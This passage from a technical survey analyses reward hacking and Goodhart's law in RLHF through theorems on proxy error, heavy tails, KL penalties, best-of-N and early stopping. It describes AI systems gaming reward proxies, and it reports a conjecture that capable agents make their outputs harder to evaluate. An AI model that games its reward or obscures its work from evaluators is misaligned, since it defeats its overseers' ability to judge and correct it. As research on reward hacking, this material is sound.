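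With more switches, the requirement soon becomes impossible to meet in practice. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so training would have to achieve an error rate below one in 1,048,576, which allows no errors.

Perfect states relax the requirement. If the true values take at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one more. Suppose that 30 of 100 states are perfect. If the proxy gives even one of them its correct score of 1, that state is among the proxy's maxima, and some optimisers will settle there. A catastrophic proxy therefore needs at least 31 errors. This protection depends on the model's rule that no proxy can score a state above 1. Reward model scores usually have no upper limit, so a single bad output with a score of 2 could beat 30 perfect ones that each score 1.

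The continuous version allows a small error everywhere and a larger one with small probability. A catastrophic proxy still always exists, and the proof constructs one by adding a thin spike at the worst state. Requiring the proxy to be smooth would help in a world with few dimensions but not in one with many. A spike that falls from 1 to 0 within a distance of 0.1 takes up as much as a fifth of a one-dimensional world of length 1. In twenty dimensions it takes up less than $10^{-21}$ of the space, so random tests would practically never find it.

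The theorem establishes the second step in full for its chosen proxy, with harm as large as the model allows. It assumes the third step by taking optimisation to the limit. It does not show how often training would produce such a proxy, which the paper says would require a probability distribution over proxies. The paper considers a distribution that favours simple functions, but the probability of any given function depends on an arbitrary choice of how to measure simplicity.

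The junction example shows how much such a distribution matters. Suppose that exactly one of the four values is wrong, that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and that the wrong value is a random number between 0 and 1. The proxy then ranks the crash highest in 2.5% of cases, when the crash's value is the wrong one and exceeds 0.9. Maximising the proxy gives an average true value of 0.825, and the best possible is 0.9.

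### Errors where the data are thin

Developers measure a reward model's average error on a data distribution, because they cannot average it evenly over everything a language model might write. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any fixed average error, some realistic data distributions still allow high *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. This happens when a bad policy keeps to behaviour that the data hardly cover. A reward model can give that behaviour the maximum score and still have a small average error if it is right about everything else.

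In the drain example, the correct answer is worth 3 and the dangerous one is worth −5, and the reference policy gives the dangerous one with probability 0.001. Suppose the data come from the reference policy and the reward model's only error is to score the dangerous answer at 4. Its average error is 9 × 0.001 = 0.009, on a scale eight points wide, but a policy that maximises the score gives the dangerous answer every time.

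The result also rules out high regret when the average error is small enough. For the dangerous answer to overtake the correct one, the reward model's errors on the two must add up to at least 8. The average error is smallest when all of this error is on the rarer answer, which gives 8 × 0.001 = 0.008. Any reward model with a smaller average error ranks the dangerous answer below the correct one.

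However, the threshold shrinks with the probability of the rarest bad answer. If that probability were one in a billion, the threshold would be 0.000000008, and almost any particular long text is much less likely than that. No developer can measure errors this small. But the calculation allows the reward model to be wrong about one text and right about all similar ones, which is unusual for a neural network. If a reward model overrates one dangerous recipe by nine points, it probably overrates others like it, some of which may be in the data.

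The KL penalty raises the threshold only slightly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the dangerous answer becomes as likely as the correct one when its score is 0.53 higher than the correct answer's. That requires an average error of about 0.0085, compared with 0.008 without the penalty. The average true reward then falls to about −1, compared with 1.19 for the reference policy. Fluri and colleagues also proved that the problem persists under the kind of regularisation used in RLHF.

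The negative half of their result therefore also concerns the second step. It shows that, for data with such a gap, *there exists* a reward model with a small error that makes a bad policy look best. The positive half covers *every* reward model whose error is below the threshold.

### Biased answers from people

A reward model can also be wrong because the comparisons are. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers feedback that is pure noise on most prompts and leans one way on a share $\alpha$ of them. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in what people truly want on that share. For *every* method that learns from at most $n$ comparisons, the ideal loss in *at least one* of the two worlds is no less than

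$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n \alpha \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon \operatorname{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the cost of acting on the wrong world, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the labels lean from 50:50.

This bound shrinks quickly as the number of comparisons grows, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*. If 5% of prompts are affected and the labels on them split 60:40, the guaranteed loss is about 17% of $\gamma$ after 100 comparisons and 0.4% after 1,000. After 64,832 comparisons, the number that Stiennon and colleagues released, it is less than $10^{-100}$ of $\gamma$.

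Gaikwad also gives a method for a learner with an oracle that flags the affected prompts. With the same figures, the method needs about 4,600 comparisons to reduce the loss to 1% of $\gamma$. The lower bound shows only that a learner without the oracle needs at least about 800, so the two results together do not prove that the oracle helps. Gaikwad outlines simulations to test the theory but reports no results from them.

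Some biases remain however many comparisons are collected, though. Suppose that people choose the more confident of two answers 60% of the time, whichever is truly better. They then give the same labels in both worlds, so no number of comparisons is enough to distinguish the worlds. Gaikwad's description of the biased labels seems to fit this case, but the proof assumes that the labels differ between the worlds, which is why its bound weakens as comparisons are added. Either way, the argument supports the first step, that the proxy is imperfect, but does not show that optimisation makes the policy worse than it was.

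### Effort that nobody measures

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Wang and Huang, makes the boldest claim of these papers, that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". It starts from five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
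4. The agent's resources are finite.
5. Each tool that the agent can use adds a dimension of quality, and so does at least a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools.

According to the paper, no alignment researcher should deny any of these. The proof also assumes that the agent acts as if it gave each measured dimension $i$ the weight $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$ and each unmeasured one only $(1-\lambda) w_i$. Here $w_i$ is the dimension's true weight, $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour.

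Wang and Huang prove from this and the first four axioms that the agent puts no more effort into any unmeasured dimension than the best allocation would, and normally less, and that the true reward ends below its maximum. The result holds for every evaluation that leaves something out. The third step follows from the assumption about behaviour, which is that the agent reaches the optimum of its distorted objective.

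The proven loss is an ideal loss, because it is measured against the best allocation and the model has no starting point. Suppose an agent has two hours to divide between accuracy, which is measured, and source-checking, which is not. Both matter equally, and each yields quality equal to the square root of the hours spent on it. The best split is one hour each, for a true reward of 2. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r = 1$ for accuracy, the agent spends 1.6 hours on accuracy and 0.4 on checking, for a true reward of 1.90.

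Suppose the untrained agent spent 0.5 hours on accuracy, 0.3 hours on checking sources, and wasted the rest. Its true reward was 1.25, so training raised it considerably, and even the unmeasured source-checking increased. There is an actual loss only if the agent started close to the best split. "Under-investment in unmeasured quality" therefore doesn't establish the fourth step, that the harm outweighs the gain. The inevitable loss can also be tiny, about 0.003 when $\lambda = 0.1$.

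The second axiom is easier to deny than Wang and Huang suggest. They argue that a reward model that outputs a single score measures only one dimension, however complex the model is inside. But the true reward is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would reach the best allocation. The agent's allocation depends on which qualities affect the score and by how much. The theorem does not apply to a reward model that responds to every quality, even with the wrong weights. Wang and Huang also concede that the distortion is weaker when effort on a measured dimension improves an unmeasured one, as careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and coherence.

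Its other main result uses the fifth axiom. If all pairs of tools interact, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and a hundred create at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of them for ten tools but 10% for a hundred. Unless evaluation effort grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero.

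Wang and Huang conclude that distortion must therefore keep growing, but their proof assumes that distortion rises whenever coverage falls, which their first result doesn't show. Their own model contradicts this assumption. An agent under no evaluation gives every dimension the weight $(1-\lambda) w_i$, which is the true weight scaled down, so it allocates its effort perfectly. With equal weights, square-root returns and $\lambda = 0.5$, an agent loses 1.1% of the best achievable true reward with ten tools, 3.5% with a hundred and only 0.5% with a thousand. The prediction that agents with many tools game their evaluations more may still be right, but it needs evidence or a different proof.

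Wang and Huang present their most alarming claims as conjectures. One is that above some level of capability, an agent will spend part of its effort making its outputs harder to evaluate. The other is that greater capability could then make the results worse for the people it works for. Both conjectures assume that evaluation covers no more of an agent's work as the agent becomes more capable, which Wang and Huang call plausible but not undeniable. Their argument for the threshold is also incomplete, because they have not shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily with capability.

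## Theorems about increasingly strong optimisation

A theorem that a harmful policy exists does not show how the true reward changes on the way to it. Another group of theorems does, by making selection on the proxy gradually stricter. They treat an output's proxy score as a sum,

$$M = V + X$$

where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The reference policy produces outputs at random, so both numbers vary from one output to the next. The simplest optimiser discards every output that scores below a threshold $m$ and picks one of the rest at random. Raising $m$ makes the optimisation stronger. Best-of-N comes close to this, since the winner usually comes from roughly the top $1/N$ of scores.

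### Normally distributed errors

Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0, $V$ with variance 1 and $X$ with variance $s^2$. The average true reward of outputs with the score $m$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{1+s^2}$$

If $s = 1$, half of any high score is error, on average. The best of 16 samples scores 2.5 on average and is worth 1.25, and the best of 8,192 scores 5.4 and is worth 2.7. This shortfall is the *regressional* Goodhart effect, one of several kinds that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. It is an example of regression to the mean, which also makes the top students in one exam do slightly less well in the next. The score overstates what the selected sample is worth, but stricter selection always improves the average result. Even with $s = 3$, when error makes up nine tenths of a high score, the best of 8,192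 samples is worth 1.2 on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine how well the proxy correlates with the true reward among the selected outputs. They prove that in the normal case this correlation falls to zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. With $s = 1$, it is 0.71 over all outputs, 0.30 within the top 1% and 0.19 within the top one in a million. The average true reward still rises, from 1.9 in the top 1% to 3.5 in the top one in a million. The correlation falls because the selected outputs have nearly the same proxy score, so the score does little to distinguish between them.

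### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Under a normal distribution, a value above 5 standard deviations is about 110 times rarer than one above 4. If the probability of exceeding $x$ is proportional to $1/x^3$, a value above 5 is only about twice as rare as one above 4. When errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high total is therefore most likely to come from a single enormous error.

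Suppose, for example, that the true reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the error exceeds $x$ with probability $(0.01/x)^3$ for every $x$ above 0.01. The average error is 0.015, and the proxy's correlation with the true reward is above 0.999. For any threshold $m$ of at least 1.01, the average true reward of the selected outputs is exactly $m/(2m-1)$.

| Threshold | Share of outputs kept | Average true reward |
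|---|---|---|
| None | all | 0.50 |
| 1.005 | 1 in 100 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560,000 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.67 |
| 11 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 0.52 |

Keeping the top 1% of outputs works almost perfectly. But any output that scores above 2 must have an error of at least 1, and with errors of that size the true reward has little effect on which outputs pass. Strict enough selection therefore eliminates the entire gain.

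El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation among the top outputs turns negative for a family of such power-law errors when the true reward is bounded. Their rule of thumb is that selection with a proxy should keep at least the top 14% of outputs if the correlation is 0.99, and at least the top 49% if it is 0.9. For the example in the table, the rule gives the top 3%, which is slightly more cautious than necessary.

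It does not carry over to other distributions. If the error is exponentially distributed with an average of 0.1, the true reward levels off at about 0.9. If both quantities follow power laws, the result depends on which has the thicker tail. When the true reward does, the correlation among the top outputs rises towards 1. When the error does, the true reward eventually falls, but in one of their examples this starts only at about the top one in four million, which is far more selective than best-of-N with 8,192 samples. For log-normal errors they have only numerical results, in which the true reward rises, falls and rises again, and they warn that these may be unreliable.

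In the worked example, the average true reward never falls below 0.5, its value without selection. If the error is independent of the true reward, selection can only raise this average or leave it unchanged, however heavy the error's tail, because an output with a higher true reward needs a smaller error to pass a given threshold. The same applies to best-of-N and the ideal KL-penalised policy, since both favour outputs with higher scores. Heavy tails can therefore cause over-optimisation, but they cannot push the average true reward below that of the reference policy unless the error and the true reward are dependent.

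### Errors that depend on the true reward

Independence is a strong assumption for a reward model. The model learns from ordinary answers, in which more detailed answers are usually better. An answer with a hundred times the usual detail is probably padded or invented, but the model still scores it highly, so the error is large and positive because the answer is bad. This is the *extremal* Goodhart effect, in which the relation between proxy and true reward changes at extreme scores.

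El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average true reward falls without limit as selection tightens. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies, and it is thickest for the worst outputs. A developer who checked the proxy's bias and typical error at every level of true reward would not detect this problem.

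They also simulate a recommender whose user gradually comes to like whatever the system has shown. The proxy uses the user's correct original tastes but assumes they change more slowly than they do. Among 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.8. The algorithm with the highest proxy score has a true reward of 986, against 56,539 for the best one. This is a very large ideal loss, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about practice.

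Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and define four outcomes of ever stricter selection:

- *No Goodhart*: the proxy stays informative and the true reward approaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation falls to zero, but the true reward still approaches its maximum.
- *Weak*: the true reward stays below some level short of its maximum.
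- *Strong*: the true reward falls to its minimum.

The 2024 paper used "strong" for any case in which further optimisation does harm. The example in the table is strong by that definition but only weak by the newer one, because the true reward falls no further than its original average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi first let $V$ and $X$ be jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. At high thresholds, the average true reward of the selected outputs is approximately

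$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

They assume that $a$ is greater than $b$, which guarantees a positive slope and makes the case benign. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. If $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, true reward falls by a quarter of a point for each additional point of proxy score. But this proxy correlates negatively with true reward even before optimisation, so a quick test on ordinary outputs would reveal the problem. When all the variables are jointly normal, a proxy that helps at first does not become harmful as optimisation gets stronger.

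They also conclude that a negative covariance improves the true reward, but this holds only at a fixed score. With variances of 1 and 0.25, changing the covariance from 0 to −0.2 raises the average true reward at a score of 2 from 1.6 to 1.88. But the negative covariance also makes high scores rarer, and the average true reward of the highest-scoring of 16 samples falls slightly, from 1.58 to 1.53.

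Their second case produces the strong effect. The true reward averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and the error follows a power law and tends to be largest when the true reward is smallest. If the error has a minimum of 1 and a density proportional to $1/x^3$, outputs that score above 100 have an average true reward of about 0.0001. In this family, a *lighter* tail makes the true reward fall faster, so tail weight alone does not determine the amount of harm.

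Best-of-N sampling can favour wrong answers even without heavy-tailed scores. Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat it as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and wrong answers. They show that with normally distributed scores, the top wrong answers can outscore the top correct ones despite a lower average, provided that wrong answers' scores vary enough.

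Suppose that half of all answers are correct, that correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and that wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Of the answers that score above 0.5, 63% are correct. This falls to 50% for scores above 2 and to 6% for scores above 4, which about one answer in 80 reaches. Best-of-N with a few hundred samples would therefore do far worse than picking an answer at random. This loss requires neither a heavy tail nor an especially powerful optimiser.

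### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers add a KL penalty partly to limit such errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty cannot do this if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. In that case, for any target score and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

The proof shifts a small amount of probability far into the tail. Suppose the reference policy's score exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for $x$ above 1, so it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A new policy produces outputs above 1,000 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. These outputs score 1,500 on average, so the average score rises by about 15. The KL divergence is about $0.01 \times \log(0.01/10^{-9})$, or 0.16 nats, and a small correction brings it to 0.15.

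The divergence is even smaller if the new policy produces higher scores less often. If instead one in every 100,000 of its outputs scores above a million, the average score again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With a normal distribution of standard deviation 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

A language model can reproduce any such change in the distribution of its outputs, so the theorem applies to RLHF. The true reward barely changes, because the new policy gives its usual answers 99,999 times in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, the change in true reward shrinks to zero as the policy's divergence does. Their term "catastrophic Goodhart" therefore describes a system that gets a very high score but is about as useful as it was before training.

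The theorem establishes only a weak form of the second step in the argument for failure, and it does not establish the third. Kwa and colleagues note that these policies are only one of many families with high scores. Which policy training produces depends on the training dynamics, and they think the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which might allow the true reward to grow too. They consider failure more likely when developers hold the divergence fixed, because a policy can then raise its score more by making rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

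A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this failure, but limiting a reward to a fixed range has drawbacks. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, it would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Another remedy is to penalise a different measure of divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence bounds the gain in score even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The Rényi divergence gives more weight than the KL divergence to outputs that have become many times more likely. For the policy that aims above a million, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18, while the KL divergence is only 0.0003. Chi-squared penalties work in the same way.

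Kwa and colleagues show that if true reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. In the normal example with $s = 1$, setting $\beta$ to 0.5 gives an average score of 4, of which 2 is true reward, and a KL divergence of 4 nats.

The result depends heavily on the error being independent of the true reward. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for outputs whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The proxy is unbiased everywhere and exactly right about the best outputs. But the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so the average true reward approaches a finite limit as the score rises. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it is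 1, because the better mediocre outputs need smaller errors to reach the same score. If the error had variance 4 for *all* outputs, the average true reward would grow without limit, so making the proxy more accurate for the best outputs removed the guarantee.

### Measurements of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 7B. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

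Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling overrates. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03. The theorem describes much larger gains for much less divergence.

They conclude that the models' scores appear light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too, because two heavy-tailed quantities rarely add up to a light-tailed one. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two small models, and 16,000 samples give little information about events rarer than one in several thousand. A model with a limited context length can produce only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The relevant test is therefore whether they look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

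Later work has not overturned the finding. Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on prompts like those the models were trained on. They added heavy tails artificially for some experiments, although their introduction cites Kwa and colleagues for heavy-tailed scores in RLHF. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that estimates of tail shape are prone to false positives, so a single report of a heavy-tailed reward model would need careful checking.

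Independent, light-tailed errors should not cause over-optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it with learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is dependence, meaning that outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in open models, or that the models in Gao and colleagues' experiments had them. If dependence is the explanation, measuring the tail of the scores is not enough to tell whether a reward model is safe to optimise.

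### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues approach strong optimisation through the information that a proxy contains. They ask how many bits about the true reward a proxy must carry if an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy is to stay above the safety threshold. Choosing between two equally likely possibilities takes one bit, so a proxy fitted to a message of $k$ bits cannot carry more than $k$ bits. Their lower bound is

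$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

The left side is the information that the proxy $\hat r$ carries about the true reward $r^*$. $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, and $v$ is slightly more than the expected true reward from maximising an unrelated objective. The divergence compares two coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $v$. An outcome's *attainability* is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and $p$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

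If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a safe proxy needs at least 4 million bits. Each comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released would supply far too few.

A simplified version of the model explains the multiplication. In this version, all outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which turns out to be attainable. The designer does not know which one when specifying the proxy. The agent will choose the highest-rated outcome in the attainable group, so the proxy must rate a safe outcome highest in most groups, which requires about 4 bits per group.

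The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. No reward model could learn anything useful in such a world. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known categories and all outcomes in a category have the same true reward. The bound then depends on how attainable whole categories are. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes may be attainable or unattainable together.

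The bound depends mostly on that argument. A particular year-long record of an electricity grid's operation is practically unattainable, but "the grid ran normally" covers a vast number of records, and a capable agent could almost certainly bring about one of them. If the most attainable category had an attainability of one half, the bound would be 8 bits instead of 4 million.

Marklund and colleagues also suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, but the bound counts only the information needed to identify a *safe* outcome, which is about 10 bits if one outcome in a thousand is safe. A reward model also has sources of information besides comparisons. It usually starts as a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, which carries information about what people want.

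Their companion result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that maximises the proxy minus a KL penalty for moving away from the best policies available without any information. However few bits the proxy may carry, some proxy and some penalty strength make the agent do better than the status quo. The only condition is that those uninformed policies sometimes differ in value. This is another existence result, and it does not show how to find the right strength or how large the gain is.

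Stopping training early can limit an agent in a similar way. Developers typically do this and then deploy a system with fixed parameters, which isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open under what conditions such a system is safe.

### What developers can measure before training

*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the effect of the reward model on best-of-N depends only on the average true reward at each rank of the proxy score. One pool of outputs with known true rewards therefore gives the result for every N up to the size of the pool. Cubing every score would turn a normal distribution into a heavy-tailed one, but best-of-N would still return the same outputs, so the tail of the scores alone cannot determine whether best-of-N fails.

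Such a pool is easy to build when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. Without such a program, people must judge thousands of outputs for a test at N = 8,192, including the highest-scoring ones, which may be the hardest to judge. Yano and Ishibashi propose a criterion that takes less work and estimates when additional samples may start to do harm. They report that it behaves as predicted on the scores of real reward models.

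Reinforcement learning is harder to test in advance. The best sequence from Kwa and colleagues' adversarial search had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama, so sampling from Llama would never produce it. Training can still reach outputs almost as unlikely, and samples from the reference policy contain no information about the reward model's errors on them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang list estimating the tail of the error as an open problem. It requires a large, unbiased sample of outputs with known true rewards and a way to tell whether the error depends on the true reward. The quantities in Marklund and colleagues' bound are even harder to estimate. Their figure of "millions or billions" of outcomes that a proxy must cover is illustrative, and measuring attainability would require averaging over every environment the agent might operate in.

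## From worst cases to typical training runs

How often optimisation goes too far is partly an empirical question. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) estimated this frequency by drawing environments and rewards at random and optimising a range of proxies in each.

### How often the true reward falls

The environments were small and artificial. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and some of the smaller grids had a cliff that the agent could slip off. Others were branching trees, or sets of up to 512 states with random transitions between them. For each environment, the team drew a true reward and a second, unrelated reward at random. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, which ranged from close copies of the true reward to functions only weakly related to it. For each proxy, they computed a policy at each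 of 27 levels of optimisation, from nearly random behaviour to nearly perfect maximisation.

The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. These cases of over-optimisation include some in which the final policy was still far better than the random initial policy, so the 19.3% doesn't measure how often training made the policy worse overall.

Most of the falls were small. Karwowski and colleagues rescaled the true reward so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. In their follow-up experiments on random environments, the average fall estimated from the fitted lines was about 0.03 or less, including cases with no fall. The fall tended to be larger and start earlier when the proxy was further from the true reward. The number of states made no clear difference. They take this as a sign that the problem will also matter in more realistic settings.

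The 19.3% figure depends on how the team sampled proxies. A reward model fitted to human choices is not a random blend of what people want and something unrelated, and nobody knows where it would fall in this range.

### Why the true reward turns

The explanation is geometric and uses the visit counts from the unhackability theorem, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. Each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and the points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. A reward corresponds to a direction in this space, because a policy's average reward rises steadily as its point moves that way. The difference between a proxy and the true reward is the angle between their directions.

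In a two-dimensional version, a walker starts on a flat field, 1 km west of a straight fence that runs north to south. The proxy rises fastest 20° north of east, and the true reward rises fastest 10° south of east, so the angle between them is 30°. The walker follows the proxy to the fence, which raises the true reward from 0 to 0.92. Walking north along the fence still raises the proxy, but it lowers the true reward by 0.17 per kilometre. If the field ends in a corner 2 km farther north than the starting point, the true reward there is 0.64, which is lower than when the walker reached the fence but still higher than at the start.

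Over open ground, both rewards rise together whenever the angle between them is below 90°. At the fence, the true reward can fall only if that angle is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the line perpendicular to the fence, which is 20° here. If the true reward had pointed 10° north of east, it would have kept rising along the fence all the way to the corner.

In a real environment, the optimiser reaches many faces and changes direction at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if it always takes the steepest available route, the proxy rises more slowly after each turn. A slower rise means that the optimiser hit the new face at closer to a right angle, so a smaller angle between the rewards is enough to make the true reward fall. The risk therefore grows with optimisation. They expect most training algorithms to follow roughly the steepest route, but do not prove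 it.

### A rule for stopping in time

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Optimisation should stop at the first step for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

Here $J_1$ is the average proxy score, $\eta_i$ lists the visit counts of policy $\pi_i$, and $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction within the feasible set. The left side is the gain in proxy score per unit of change in behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the next step would lower some true reward within the angle $\theta$ if and only if the inequality holds. If each step gains less than the one before, no other stopping point on the route has a better worst case.

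In the field, the walker gains 1 unit of proxy per kilometre over open ground and sin 20°, or 0.34 units, per kilometre along the fence. With $\theta$ at 30°, the threshold is 0.5. The gain along the fence is below this, so the walker stops at the fence, where the true reward peaks.

But the rule has to allow for every true reward within 30° of the proxy, including one that points 50° north of east. Walking on to the corner would raise that reward from 0.92 to 2.17, and the rule gives up all that gain.

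In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also lost a lot of true reward. By Karwowski and colleagues' figures, the average loss was about 10% in random environments and 44% in grids with a cliff. In the random environments, half of the cases lost practically nothing and a quarter lost more than 14%. Even among cases where the true reward would have fallen, their fitted line implies that stopping early lost more true reward than it saved unless the fall exceeded about 0.21. The rule therefore makes sense mainly where any fall is unacceptable, and they recommend it for such cases.

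Using the rule on a language model would be difficult. A developer who sets the angle $\theta$ too low loses the guarantee, and the visit counts would cover every text the model might write. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements and the visit counts from samples, which they admit may be expensive and noisy. They also describe a version in which training continues with a better proxy whenever the rule would have stopped it. This version reaches the best policy, but only if the successive proxies become arbitrarily accurate.

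### Reinforcement is not maximisation

Karwowski and colleagues computed their policies by value iteration, which repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) uses this algorithm to illustrate how idealised reinforcement learning theory is. If taking drugs on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, value iteration would eventually send the agent there. Theorems that guarantee the best policy require this kind of exhaustive coverage. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so Turner concludes that these theorems do not apply to real agents.

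His argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which reinforce only what the policy produces. Behaviour that never occurs during training is therefore not reinforced, even if the reward model would have scored it highly.

The four answers about the blocked drain show how much this can matter. Suppose the reward model gives the dangerous answer, D, a score of 2.1 and the correct one, C, a score of 2. The policy with the highest average score always gives D. Now take a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, and let an answer's probability be proportional to the exponential of its number. Without a KL penalty, the average policy-gradient update changes each number in proportion to

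$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the answer's probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. At the start $\bar r$ is 0.70, so C's number rises at a rate of 0.2 × 1.30, or 0.26, and D's at 0.001 × 1.40, or 0.0014. D falls further behind despite its higher score. By the time C has 99% of the probability, D has dropped from one in 1,000 to about one in 11,000. D would win in the end, but only after more than a hundred million times as many updates.

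This protection disappears if the flaw is common and large. If D made up 3% of answers at the start and scored 10, its share would rise faster than C's from the first update. A real network also uses the same parameters for different answers. C and D are both fluent and detailed, so training that favours C may make D more likely too.

Turner also claims that trained agents will not come to value reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Training selects for getting reward, but it selects equally for whatever accompanies reward in training, such as putting rubbish in a bin. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce creatures that care about fitness itself.

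The argument that proxy-trained systems fail does not assume that they are reward optimisers. A summariser can learn to end every summary with "What should I do?", a harmful habit that the reward model overrates, without having any concept of reward. Turner's point about motives therefore does little to weaken the third step, that training reaches a harmful policy. His point about exploration does weaken that step, because it means we can't infer that training will reach the policy that maximises the proxy.

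### More search brings the two closer

The amount of search determines how much this weakens the step from worst cases to typical training runs. An output with a probability of one in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 samples, but it will almost certainly appear among ten million, and training can then reinforce it. Best-of-N sampling can select such an output without gradual reinforcement, and so can agents that use a reward model to search through possible plans.

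According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern made the broader objection to Turner that reward is the optimisation target for a wide range of algorithms. The post includes a request for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms these are. Turner limits his essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment, and he says he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model.

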